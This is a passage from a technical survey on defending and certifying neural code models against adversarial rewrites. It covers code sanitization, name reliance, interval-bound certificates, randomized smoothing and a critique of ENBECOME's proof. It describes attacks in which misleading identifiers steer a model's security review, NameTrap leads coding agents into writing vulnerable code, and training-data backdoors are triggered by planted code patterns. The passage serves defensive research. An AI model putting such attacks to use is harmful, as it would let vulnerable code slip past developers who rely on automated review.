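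SymC did less well when the researchers applied other rewrites, including renaming and adding unused statements. It beat code2seq by 30.8% but trailed Code Llama by 10%. Pei and colleagues think Code Llama benefits from its training on natural language, which helps with choosing names.

They also say their framework could cover renaming, since a renaming is a permutation of the vocabulary. Dead code is harder to cover because their mathematics requires every transformation to be reversible, and inserting or deleting statements is not.

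### Cleaning code before a language model reads it

A developer using someone else's language model can't change its architecture, but can change the text it reads. *CodeSentinel* (2026) looks for suspicious comments, strings and names, then removes or replaces them in the model's copy, leaving the original files unchanged. In one example, a misleading identifier influenced a model's security review of C code, and replacing it restored the safe decision.

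*CodeSentinel* changes only the parts of the code that its detector flags as suspicious, so an attack can get through if the detector misses it. The detector's average F1 across six kinds of attack was 0.80. *Evaluate-and-Purify* has a similar weakness. It uses a language model to find names that an attacker may have changed and replace them with plausible ones. The result looks more natural than code with placeholders such as `VAR1`, but it still depends on the attacker's names, which might also mislead the language model.

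Removing all text of one kind, such as comments, gives a stronger guarantee but may change how the model treats ordinary code. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), removing comments and preprocessor directives from C and C++ code stopped every attack hidden in them. It also changed the results on unattacked code, where Llama 3.1 8B flagged 1,685 vulnerable functions instead of 1,552. The increase shows that the removed text had been affecting the model's decisions.

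A model may also do worse if the cleaned code looks different from its training data. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* found that just removing line breaks lowered the performance of PDBERT, a vulnerability detector, by about 6.9%.

Attackers can also use rewrites that a partial canonicalization tool doesn't standardise. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) studies attackers who plant a coding pattern in the training data so that the model gives a wrong answer whenever it sees that pattern. Converting all the training code to a uniform style did very little to stop these attacks.

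### Are names legitimate evidence?

The main objection to hiding names is that they tell the reader what a program is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked language models to summarise Python classes with and without meaningful names. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but without the names it described the code line by line and never mentioned the game. The average score for its class summaries, which GPT-4o itself judged, fell from 87.3 to 58.7. On programming-contest solutions, where names are often one or two letters, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

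A summary should describe what the programmer meant the code to do, so it is reasonable for a model to use names when writing one. But language models also rely on names when they shouldn't need them. Le and colleagues asked models to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on its variable names. On the Python classes, the share of correct first answers fell from 85.7% to 76.1% when the names were removed. Le and colleagues suspect that familiar names help the models recall memorised code.

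Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, consider names useful but not always reliable, and think a model should revise its interpretation when a name conflicts with the code. The models they tested often failed to do this. When they replaced a program's names with those from an unrelated program, the models' answers often moved towards the meaning of the unrelated program. Neither the prompts nor the fine-tuning they tried removed the problem. Names mattered less in type inference when the surrounding code was enough to determine the type.

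Hiding names is most justified in security, where an attacker may have chosen them. *NameTrap* (2026) shows that misleading names can lead coding agents to write vulnerable code. Reminding the agents to avoid vulnerabilities lowered the attack's average success rate only from 22.3% to 19.2%.

Even in security, however, hiding names can remove useful evidence. A model can recognise a write past the end of an array without knowing the array's name. But if a function named `isAdmin` returns true for ordinary users, its name may be the only sign that something is wrong. A detector could therefore analyse the code with and without names, and send programs to a human reviewer when the two answers differ.

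## Can bounds on the network's outputs prove robustness?

Researchers can leave names in the model's input, rather than hide them, and try to prove that the model's answer for a given program stays the same under every allowed rewrite. Such a proof is called a certificate.

The proof covers only that program and those rewrites. A certificate for renaming three variables implies nothing about dead statements, and the answer it protects may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. This gives a lower bound to set against the upper bound from attacks:

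$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

A failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack. The model may be fragile, or the proof method may be too crude.

### Checking every name

The simplest way to certify robustness is enumeration, or running the model on every allowed version of the program. Bielik and Vechev suggested this for type predictions that depend on only a few names after edges are removed, but they didn't carry it out.

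Enumeration quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. This table assumes 5,000 names and a hundredth of a second per run:

| Variables to rename | Programs to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 25 million | 3 days |
| 3 | 125 billion | 40 years |
| 4 | 625 trillion | 200,000 years |

Checking one more variable in the same time would take five thousand times as much hardware. Shortening the list of names helps more. With ten plausible names per variable, four variables give 10,000 programs, which take less than two minutes to check.

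### Boxes instead of lists

Interval bound propagation bounds the network's outputs for all the names at once, without listing them. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied it to text classifiers. Their attacker could replace any or all of the words in a film review with similar ones, which gave the median review $10^{31}$ possible versions.

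The method starts from the embeddings of the allowed words. If $S$ is the set of words allowed at some position and $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the embedding of word $w$, the bounds for that coordinate are

$$\ell_j = \min_{w \in S} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in S} \phi(w)_j$$

Together, these intervals form a box that contains every allowed embedding. The method then computes a box for the output of each layer from the box for its input. In a linear layer, the lowest possible output comes from the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The method applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to both ends of the interval. To multiply two intervals, it computes the four products of their ends and keeps the smallest and largest.

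At the last layer, every label has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the correct label is above the highest score of every other label, no allowed combination of words can change the answer. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, however many combinations there are.

### One proof that works and one that fails

Suppose a detector must label a function "vulnerable" or "safe", the correct answer is "vulnerable", and an attacker may call one variable `buf`, `data` or `tmp`. Each name has an embedding $(x_1, x_2)$ with two coordinates. The network has one linear layer followed by a ReLU:

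$$\text{vulnerable} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + b), \qquad \text{safe} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The table shows the scores for two versions of the network, one with $b = 2$ and one with $b = -1$. All the numbers are made up.

| Input | Embedding | "Vulnerable", $b = 2$ | "Vulnerable", $b = -1$ | "Safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `buf` | (1, 3) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| `data` | (2, 2) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| `tmp` | (3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
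| Box around all three | 1 to 3, 1 to 3 | 4 to 8 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 2 |

With $b = 2$, the score for "vulnerable" is at least 4 and the score for "safe" is at most 2, so the proof succeeds. With $b = -1$, the lowest score for "vulnerable" is 1, which is below the highest score for "safe", 2, so the proof fails. Yet the network gives the right answer for all three names, so no attack exists.

The proof fails because of two problems together. The box contains points that belong to no name, such as (1, 1), where "vulnerable" gets its score of 1. The method also bounds the two scores separately, so it compares the score for "vulnerable" at (1, 1) with the score for "safe" at (3, 1), although the variable can't have both embeddings at once. Fixing either problem would make the proof work. Over the three real names alone, the lowest score for "vulnerable" is 3 and the highest for "safe" is 2. If the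 method instead compared both scores at the same point, "vulnerable" would win by at least 1 everywhere in the box.

### Training on the bound

In a deep network, each layer adds slack of this kind, and an ordinarily trained network usually ends up with bounds too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to have tight bounds. They minimise

$$(1 - \kappa)\, L + \kappa\, U$$

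where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $U$ is the highest loss that the bounds allow, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. Training starts with boxes shrunk to a single point and slowly expands them to full size. The network also learns to rearrange its embeddings so that interchangeable words fit snugly into a box.

Unlike the search in adversarial training, the bound never underestimates the worst loss, but it may penalise the network for inputs that don't exist.

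The networks trained on the bound classified 75% of film reviews correctly when an adversary chose the words, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after data augmentation.

### A small language for rewrites

Unlike word substitutions, deletions and insersions change the length of a text and shift everything that follows, so a box around each position no longer describes the possible inputs well. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) addresses this with a training method called A3T.

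They first define a small language for describing what an attacker may do. A transformation consists of a rule for which pieces of text it matches and a rule for what may replace them. The attacker's options are a list

$$\{(T_1, \delta_1), \dots, (T_n, \delta_n)\}$$

in which the attacker may use transformation $T_i$ up to $\delta_i$ times, on pieces that don't overlap. For example, one list allows up to two deletions of minor words such as "the" and up to two replacements by synonyms.

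A3T then splits the list, using boxes for substitutions and search to find damaging deletions, insertions and duplications. For each training text, the search finds a few bad variants. A3T puts a box around everything the substitutions could do to each variant and trains the network on the worst resulting bound. Because the search may miss a worse variant, this number is not a reliable upper or lower bound, so A3T can't issue certificates.

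Zhang and colleagues instead measured exhaustive accuracy, the share of test texts that the model gets right in every allowed version, by enumerating the versions. All the experiments used English text. These are the results for convolutional networks that judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive:

| Training | Clean, deletions and synonyms | Exhaustive, deletions and synonyms | Clean, duplications and synonyms | Exhaustive, duplications and synonyms |
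|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.4% | 64.4% | 82.4% | 47.9% |
| Adversarial (HotFlip) | 80.8% | 68.3% | 80.8% | 56.0% |
| A3T | 79.9% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 62.7% |

Accuracy under a gradient-based attack can be a misleading measure of robustness. In a separate test with typing errors, the network trained against HotFlip, a gradient-based attack on text, scored 70.4% under that attack, while A3T scored 65.0%. When the researchers checked every allowed typo, the HotFlip-trained network got only 33.4% right and A3T got 55.2%.

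Using boxes for everything, including swapped letters, can also work badly. For a network that reads single characters, this lowered clean accuracy to 58.8%, compared with 70.2% for A3T and 77.0% for normal training.

### Certificates for recurrent networks

A year later, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presented ARC, which does produce certificates. It works for LSTMs, recurrent networks that process one word at a time and keep a summary of the words so far, called the state.

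ARC uses the fact that many variants of a text begin the same way. Suppose the attacker may delete either "to" or "the" from "to the movie". If one word has been deleted, the network reaches "movie" in one of two states, having read only "the" or only "to". ARC puts a single box around both states and processes "movie" once from there. It keeps a separate box for the sentence with no deletion so far, then combines the boxes at the end and checks the scores. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of variants can grow far faster.

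Here are the results for film-review sentences with up to two deletions and two synonyms:

| Training of the LSTM | Clean | Under HotFlip | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.6% | 71.9% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Data augmentation | 84.0% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial (HotFlip) | 84.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% | 4.3% |
| ARC | 82.5% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.5% |

The normally trained network is robust on 68.9% of the sentences, but ARC can prove it for only 4.6%. Nearly all of the difference comes from loose bounds. Training on the bounds lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and narrowed the gap to 4.5 points. With duplications instead of deletions, the ARC-trained network had a clean accuracy of 80.2% and a certified accuracy of 58.7%. The 2021 paper gives the certified accuracy as 55.4%, but Zhang (2024) corrected this figure in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered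 Software* after finding that the program also covered some cases with three duplications.

ARC's advantage over A3T is mainly in its proofs. Zhang and colleagues report that ARC's exhaustive accuracy was 6.8 and 6.3 points higher on the two lists of changes, but they compared it with a weaker version of A3T that searches by gradient. Compared with the version in the table above, ARC leads by 5.8 points with deletions and 1.3 with duplications. LSTMs also did better than convolutional networks before any robust training.

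More precise bounds take longer to compute. POPQORN, an older verifier for recurrent networks, certified 28% of a sample of sentences for a normally trained LSTM, while ARC certified 5%. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

ARC also has a version for networks that take trees as input, which is the closest these experiments come to source code. On sentences parsed into grammatical trees, with five possible labels, the networks had about 46% clean accuracy and 17% to 31% certified accuracy, depending on the allowed changes.

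### From film reviews to functions

A function is often much longer than a sentence from a review, and in a recurrent network the bounds can widen with every extra token. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies models that read text in photographs, found that the bounds for LSTMs lost more precision as the text got longer. A model that predicted all the characters in parallel avoided the problem.

Transformers also process their input in parallel, but they rely on attention, which computes a score for each pair of tokens and uses the scores to take weighted averages of the tokens' contents. Each score is a product of two vectors, and an attacker may be able to change both. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that this product is the reason attention is hard to bound. When each entry of both vectors can vary independently within a range, finding the exact worst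 case is NP-hard even for two tokens, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely to exist.

The same work has a more encouraging result for renaming. If each token can take only a few listed values, the exact worst case for a single attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) can be found efficiently. But GPT-2 small, the model in the experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads. After the first layer, a token's vector depends on the other tokens it attended to, so a short list of names produces a very long list of possible vectors. For continuous changes, Ataei developed bounds that were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of CROWN, a standard verifier, but these bounds also cover only one head at a time.

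Renaming a variable changes every occurrence in the same way, whereas a synonym can replace one word in a text and leave the rest alone. Boxes don't capture this link between occurrences. If a variable occurs eight times and has three possible new names, there are only four programs to consider, including the original, but boxes at the eight positions cover all 65,536 combinations of names. A3T's language has the same limitation, because its rules replace each matching piece separately.

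Interval bounds lose precision, for example, when attention multiplies two numbers that come from the same variable. If a number $x$ lies between −2 and 2, then $x \cdot x$ lies between 0 and 4. The rule for multiplying intervals treats the two factors as unrelated, so it gives −4 to 4.

Most current code models also split long names into several tokens. `buf` may be one token and `upperhexdigits` four or five, so renaming a variable can change the program's length at every occurrence. A simple box works only if every candidate name fills the same position. ARC can handle changes in length, but it would have to track many of them at once.

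Rewrites that change a program's structure are harder still, since turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop moves and replaces many tokens together. A verifier could divide the work as A3T does, by listing every allowed structural change, leaving holes for the new names as Ramakrishnan and colleagues do in their sketches, and putting a box in each hole. Unlike an adversary, it would have to check every sketch, so this would probably be practical only for one or two rewrites at a time.

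### Has anyone certified a Transformer on code?

Zhang took a step in this direction by extending ARC to a small Transformer that reads from left to right, as GPT models do. Ordinary attention looks at all the earlier tokens together, while ARC needs a state that it can update one token at a time. The solution is to compute the weighted average as a running total:

$$g_i = \log\left(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\right), \qquad f_i = \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})\, v_i + \sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)\, f_{i-1}$$

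Here $s_i$ is the attention score of token $i$, $v_i$ is the vector it contributes, $g_i$ is the logarithm of the total weight so far, and $f_i$ is the average so far. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The result equals ordinary attention but takes longer to compute because the model can no longer process the tokens in parallel. Zhang also had to keep track of where each token ends up, because a Transformer adds information about position to every embedding.

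On film-review sentences with duplications and synonyms, this Transformer had a clean accuracy of 79.2% and a certified accuracy of 64.8%. With normal training instead, the figures were 79.9% and 9.1%. The network had only one layer and no layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors and is standard in real models. The method also can't handle Transformers that read in both directions, such as CodeBERT and similar encoders, which researchers have tested most often for robustness on code.

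Zhang names code models as future work. In 2020, Bielik and Vechev had already described applying interval bounds to realistic networks for code as an open problem, and it seems no one has yet published a certificate of this kind for a Transformer on code. In March 2026, Han and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to certify the robustness of neural code models. That claim leaves out guarantees built into a model's design, such as SymC's for reordered statements. Han and colleagues certify robustness using votes over randomly renamed copies of a program, which requires no bounds on the values inside the network.

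## Can voting over randomly renamed copies give a guarantee?

Randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and returns the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the input can't alter that answer. This guarantee depends only on the model's answers, so it applies to networks of any size.

Han and colleagues adapted earlier proofs for images and text to source code. Their method, ENBECOME, did well against the attacks they tried, but its proof has gaps.

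### Hiding most of the input

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) considers attackers who can change a few pixels of an image to any value. The method makes copies of the image, and in each copy it keeps a few pixels chosen at random and blanks out the rest. A network trained on such images then classifies every copy.

Suppose an image has $h$ pixels, each copy shows $k$ of them, and the attacker changes $r$. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed pixel is

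$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-r}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible choices of $k$ pixels that avoid the $r$ changed ones.

If a copy shows none of the changed pixels, it is identical to the copy that the same choice of pixels would give for the original image, so the network gives the same answer. Only the other copies can change their votes. If the correct answer wins a share $p$ of the votes on the original image, it keeps at least $p - \Delta$ after the attack. It therefore still wins if

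$$p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The proof holds for any network and any search method the attacker uses. It assumes the worst case, in which every copy that shows a changed pixel switches from the right answer to a wrong one. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that the bound is often loose.

There are far too many possible copies to run them all. Levine and Feizi estimate $p$ from 10,000 random copies and use a lower bound on $p$, so their certificates hold with 95% confidence.

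On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, each copy kept 45 pixels. If an attacker changes eight pixels, about 38% of the copies include at least one of them, so the correct answer needs about 88% of the original votes to guarantee a win. More than half of the test images met this condition. Accuracy was 96.7%, compared with about 99% for an unprotected network. Accuracy fell further on the CIFAR-10 photographs, from 93.0% to 78.3%, with a median certified radius of seven pixels.

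What replaces the hidden pixels also matters. Lee and colleagues' method, developed at the same time, fills them with random values, so the network can't distinguish them from real pixels. Its median certified radius on the digits was four pixels, compared with eight for Levine and Feizi's method.

### From pixels to words

RanMASK, from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hides words in the same way, using the blank marker that models such as BERT learn to fill in during pre-training. On short news articles, hiding 90% of the words gave a median certified radius of five words and 91.1% accuracy. On sentences from film reviews, the model couldn't learn the task with 90% of the words hidden, because a verdict often depends on one or two words. *RobustMask* (2025) extended random masking to models that rank texts.

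Zeng and colleagues also tried to tighten the bound. A copy that was already wrong before the attack can't lose a correct vote, so they multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the share of correct votes among the copies that show a changed word:

$$p - \beta\Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This formula is valid, but $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated it for words picked at random, found it close to $p$, and used $p$ instead. But an attacker would pick the words that matter most. If "love" is the only positive word in a review, the copies that show it are the most likely to vote correctly, so $\beta$ for that word can be much higher than $p$.

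The substitution makes certificates easier to get. For a 43-word article with four words visible, certifying a radius of five requires 90% of the votes under Levine and Feizi's formula but 84% with $p$ in place of $\beta$. Articles with a vote share between these figures get a certificate that the proof doesn't support. *MaskPure* (2024), another defence for text classifiers, uses the same approximation.

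Zeng and colleagues also warn that voting can make a model look more robust than it is. Many attacks try changing one word after another and keep the changes that lower the model's confidence. When the vote is nearly unanimous, the vote shares barely change until the answer flips, so the attack gets little guidance. With only 5% of the words hidden, accuracy under one such attack was 68.6% when the model reported vote shares and 13.2% when it averaged the network's raw scores. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) also concludes that plain random masking owes much of its apparent robustness to misleading the attack.

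### Random edits to 90% of the names

Masking arbitrary words in a program would break its syntax, so ENBECOME changes only identifiers. It makes 100 copies of the program, and in each copy it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in them. For example, `env` may become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. All occurrences of a name within a copy change in the same way. The model classifies each copy, and ENBECOME returns the majority answer. The method needs no training and no access to the model's weights.

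Han and colleagues tested it with three attacks on CodeBERT. MHM and ALERT rename identifiers, while CODA also changes the structure of the code. These are the results for defect detection:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | MHM success | ALERT success | CODA success | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 36.12% | 46.80% | 44.39% | 42.43% |
| SPACE | 64.23% | 23.40% | 29.85% | 28.64% | 27.29% |
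| RoPGen | 63.40% | 20.50% | 21.47% | 23.34% | 21.77% |
| ENBECOME | 62.15% | 8.80% | 8.74% | 11.70% | 9.74% |

ENBECOME cut the average attack success rate by more than three quarters. The abstract describes the 0.29-point change in clean accuracy as a drop, but the detailed results show a rise. All three attacks are older than ENBECOME, and none was designed to defeat a vote.

The improvement probably occurs because an adversarial name often works only with its exact spelling, which random edits change. In a separate test with ALERT, editing about 30% of the characters in each selected name lowered attack success from 47.0% to 10.2%, and raising the rate to 100% lowered it only slightly further, to 9.1%. Using 10,000 copies instead of 100 made no difference.

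The method also helped other models, including the language models StarCoder and CodeLlama. The attack here is ALERT, and the radius is the average number of renamed identifiers that the certificate is supposed to cover.

| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after | Claimed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31% → 63.10% | 79.11% → 25.46% | 1.43 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20% → 63.61% | 77.88% → 13.32% | 1.61 |
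| StarCoder | 50.14% → 49.01% | 86.54% → 30.04% | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16% → 45.75% | 68.74% → 28.65% | 1.02 |

The results for StarCoder and CodeLlama are hard to interpret because neither model did better than random guessing, which would be right about half the time on a task with two possible answers. Even a model that called every function defective would get unanimous votes, and therefore the largest possible radius on every defective function.

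ENBECOME avoids retraining but makes each prediction slower. Classifying the copies took 0.72 seconds per program, compared with about 0.01 for SPACE and RoPGen. Making the copies took another 1,328 seconds for a test set of 1,000 programs, which Han and colleagues count separately as preparation. Since every new program needs its own copies, the full time is closer to two seconds per program.

For CodeBERT, Han and colleagues report an average certified radius of 1.63 on defect detection, where programs have 6.55 identifiers on average. On clone detection, the average radius is 2.39 and programs have 8.20 identifiers on average.

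### Why the certificate doesn't hold

The proof follows Levine and Feizi's, with identifiers in place of pixels. Both rely on the fact that a copy hiding every changed item looks the same whether it comes from the original or the attacked input. ENBECOME doesn't hide the selected names, because it only edits their characters, while the proof assumes it masks them. If an attacker renames `env` to `password`, a copy of the original program may contain `enQ`, while a copy of the attacked one contains `passwQrd`, which leaves most of the attacker's word in the model's input.

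An extreme example shows that the certificate can be false. Suppose a detector labels a function "safe" if any name in it contains at least ten q's, and classifies every other function correctly. Given an ordinary defective function, it classifies all 100 copies correctly, so the function receives a certificate. The attacker then renames one variable to a string of 200 q's. Random edits will almost certainly leave dozens of q's in every copy, so the detector labels all 100 "safe". This counterexample refutes the proof, which is meant to cover any model.

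Character edits can turn any name into any other, as Han and colleagues point out, but a few random edits will almost never turn `env` into `password`. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) explain in *RS-Del* that a certificate doesn't require the random changes to resemble the attacker's, but it does require any two inputs within the radius to produce nearly the same distribution of copies. Under ENBECOME's edits, two very different names don't produce nearly the same distribution.

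The proof has another error, which would remain even if the names were masked. It requires the probability that a copy both votes correctly and shows a renamed identifier, but it uses the product of the two separate probabilities instead. This is justified only if the two events are independent or negatively correlated. The step closely resembles RanMASK's approximation of $\beta$ by $p$, but Han and colleagues present it as part of an exact proof.

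For example, suppose a program has six identifiers and each copy shows two of them, so there are 15 possible pairs. The model is right for 12 pairs. Each identifier appears in five pairs, so the product formula gives a lower bound of $\tfrac{12}{15} \times (1 - \tfrac{5}{15})$, or 53%, on the share of votes that stay correct after one renaming. But the attacker may choose an identifier for which the model is right on all five pairs. If the new name flips all five votes, only seven of the 15 stay correct and the majority vote is wrong. Levine and Feizi's formula gives $\tfrac{12}{15} - \tfrac{5}{15}$, or 47%, which is too low for a certificate.

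### Two readings of the same formula

The paper is also unclear about what $k$ stands for. In one place it describes the selected identifiers as those to be edited, and in another as those left visible.

The choice makes a large difference. If all 100 copies of a program with six identifiers give the right answer, then at ENBECOME's 99.9% confidence level, at least 93.3% of all possible copies would be right. The majority is therefore certain to be right as long as fewer than 43.3% of the copies show a renamed identifier. The table shows how often that happens if the other names are properly masked.

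| Visible names | One renamed | Two renamed | Three renamed | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6 |
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 95% | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

ENBECOME edits five of the six names and keeps one. The radius is 2 if $k$ counts the name it keeps, but 0 if $k$ counts the five it edits. The second reading is safer here because the model's input still contains parts of the edited names.

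The reported average of 1.63 almost certainly comes from counting only the names that ENBECOME leaves unchanged. If the 90% of names it edits counted as visible, a single renaming would appear in most copies, and even a unanimous vote wouldn't be enough for a certificate.

The reported radii may also be one too high. The algorithm increases the radius until the condition fails, then seems to return the value at which it failed. In the example, it would return 3, although the condition holds only up to 2. Han and colleagues state the guarantee only for fewer renamings than the returned number.

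RanMASK's published algorithm stops in the same way. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) retested RanMASK on the news articles in *CERT-ED* and found a median radius of two words. Zeng and colleagues had reported three to five when hiding at least 80% of the words. The extra step may explain part of the gap, though the two groups also trained their own models.

### Replacing the names completely

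The certificate can be repaired by replacing each hidden name with a placeholder that doesn't depend on the old name in any way, including its length. Here is one such copy of the `spread` method from the discussion of anonymization, with only `low` left visible:

```java
int spread(int[] VAR1) {
    int low = min(VAR1);
    int VAR3 = max(VAR1);
    return VAR3 - low;
}
```

An attacker who renames `prices` and `high` can't change this copy. Levine and Feizi's argument then applies to identifiers as it does to pixels, provided the method also chooses which names to hide independently of what they are. The formula should subtract $\Delta$ without multiplying it by a vote share.

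For the program with six identifiers and 100 unanimous votes, the repaired certificate has a radius of 2. If only 90 of the 100 copies are right, the lower bound on the vote share falls to about 78% and the radius falls to 1. Running 1,000 copies would raise the bound for a unanimous vote to 99.3%. The radius would still be 2, because three renamed identifiers would appear in exactly half of the copies.

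The repair would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, because placeholders remove the fragments of names that ENBECOME's edits leave, and those fragments may help the model. Levine and Feizi, and Zeng and colleagues, train their networks on masked inputs. A code model might also need such training, in which case the method would lose one of its main advantages. Placeholders that the model can recognise would probably work better than random names, since blank pixels gave larger radii than random ones. Researchers would also have to measure the certified radii again, because the published votes come from copies with partly readable names.

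Even then, an added dead statement would appear in every copy, so ENBECOME's good results against CODA's structural changes would remain purely empirical.

### Certificates for malware bytes

Detectors that read compiled programs as bytes face a different problem. If an attacker inserts one byte near the start of a file, every later byte moves, and a method that compares position by position sees a change almost everywhere. *RS-Del* deals with this by deleting bytes. For each copy, it deletes every byte with a high probability $q$, and the detector classifies what is left. An inserted byte that gets deleted leaves no trace. Huang and colleagues prove that random deletions are enough to certify against insertions, deletions and substitutions together. With equal thresholds for both labels, the prediction is safe against $r$ edits if

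$$p - (1 - q^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $q^r$ is the chance that $r$ given bytes are all deleted. On one collection of Windows programs, deleting 99.5% of the bytes gave a median certified radius of 137 bytes. Accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without the defence.

Even a unanimous vote could certify a radius of only 138 bytes at this deletion rate, so the votes were already close to unanimous. Raising the radius much further requires deleting more bytes, which leaves the detector fewer bytes to classify. At a deletion rate of 99.9%, the median radius was 688 bytes, but accuracy fell to 83.7%.

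The median radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a file, but it can still matter against simple evasion. Huang and colleagues ran a set of YARA rules, which security companies use to recognise malware by patterns in its bytes, and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. However, four of the six published attacks they tried changed far more bytes than the certificate covers. *RS-Del* often made such attacks less successful, but without a guarantee.

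In 2024, *CERT-ED* extended the method to text classifiers with more than two labels. On news articles averaging 385 words, it certified robustness to a median of eight word edits. Its accuracy was 92.1%, compared with 94.2% for the undefended model.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, list two related malware defences from 2024. One votes over chunks of a file but offers no certificate, and the other, CertRob, certifies detectors of malicious PDF files. Their own method works on 2,381 features extracted from a program, such as statistics about its strings and headers. For each copy, it sets 20% of the feature groups to zero and adds random noise to a tenth of the features in the rest. It then computes the radius as

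$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p$ is a lower bound on the winning vote share and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This formula comes from a proof for normally distributed noise on every input. Here most features receive none, so an attacker's change to one of them often reaches the detector intact. The hiding of feature groups can't supply a certificate either, because each group stays visible in 80% of the copies. As with ENBECOME, the proof describes a different procedure from the one that produced the copies.

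The experiments also provide little evidence about evasion. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a tool that changes a program's machine code but keeps its behaviour. The undefended detector still caught 99.80% of it, compared with 99.86% for the defended one. A clear difference appeared only after the researchers added artificial noise to the features.

### Changing six names is as easy as changing two

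Even a valid radius of 2 would offer little protection against a deliberate attacker, because a script can rename every local variable in a function at once without changing what the function does. A limit on the number of changes makes some sense for text, where replacing many words may alter the meaning, and for compiled programs, where a careless edit may stop the program from running.

More votes can't solve this problem. If each copy shows at least one of a program's $h$ names, the chance that it shows one of the $r$ renamed ones is at least $r/h$. The certificate requires this chance to be below one half, so it can't cover renaming half or more of the names. To cover renaming all of them, the copies must show no names, but this is full anonymization, which makes the vote unnecessary.

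A small radius is more useful when something else limits how many names can change. For instance, other code may depend on most of the names, or a reviewer may notice a patch that renames everything. A developer could also use the radius to check that a warning won't disappear just because a colleague renames one or two variables.

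## How should a defence of a code model be tested?

ENBECOME's certificates don't hold, so the case for it rests on how well it resisted attacks, as it does for adversarial training and every other defence without a valid proof. A weak defence will look strong if it is tested against a weak attack. Researchers working on image classifiers made this mistake many times before they settled on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and run against the defended model.

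### Defences that only hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without eliminating the images that fool the network. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

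A defence can make gradients useless by including a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may also be random, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next, or it may process the input so many times in a row that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

One of the random defences resized and padded each image by random amounts. Its inventors' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered an attack over many more of the random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues did it by averaging the gradient over a sample of random changes $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

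$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\,[f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attack reduced accuracy to zero. When a step had no usable derivative, the attack ran it normally to get the network's answer, but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This approximation works when the step changes the image only slightly.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that held up. But how well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in training. Another team combined it with a coarse encoding of pixel values and reported 80% accuracy under attack. A better attack lowered this to 30%, well below the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method without the encoding.

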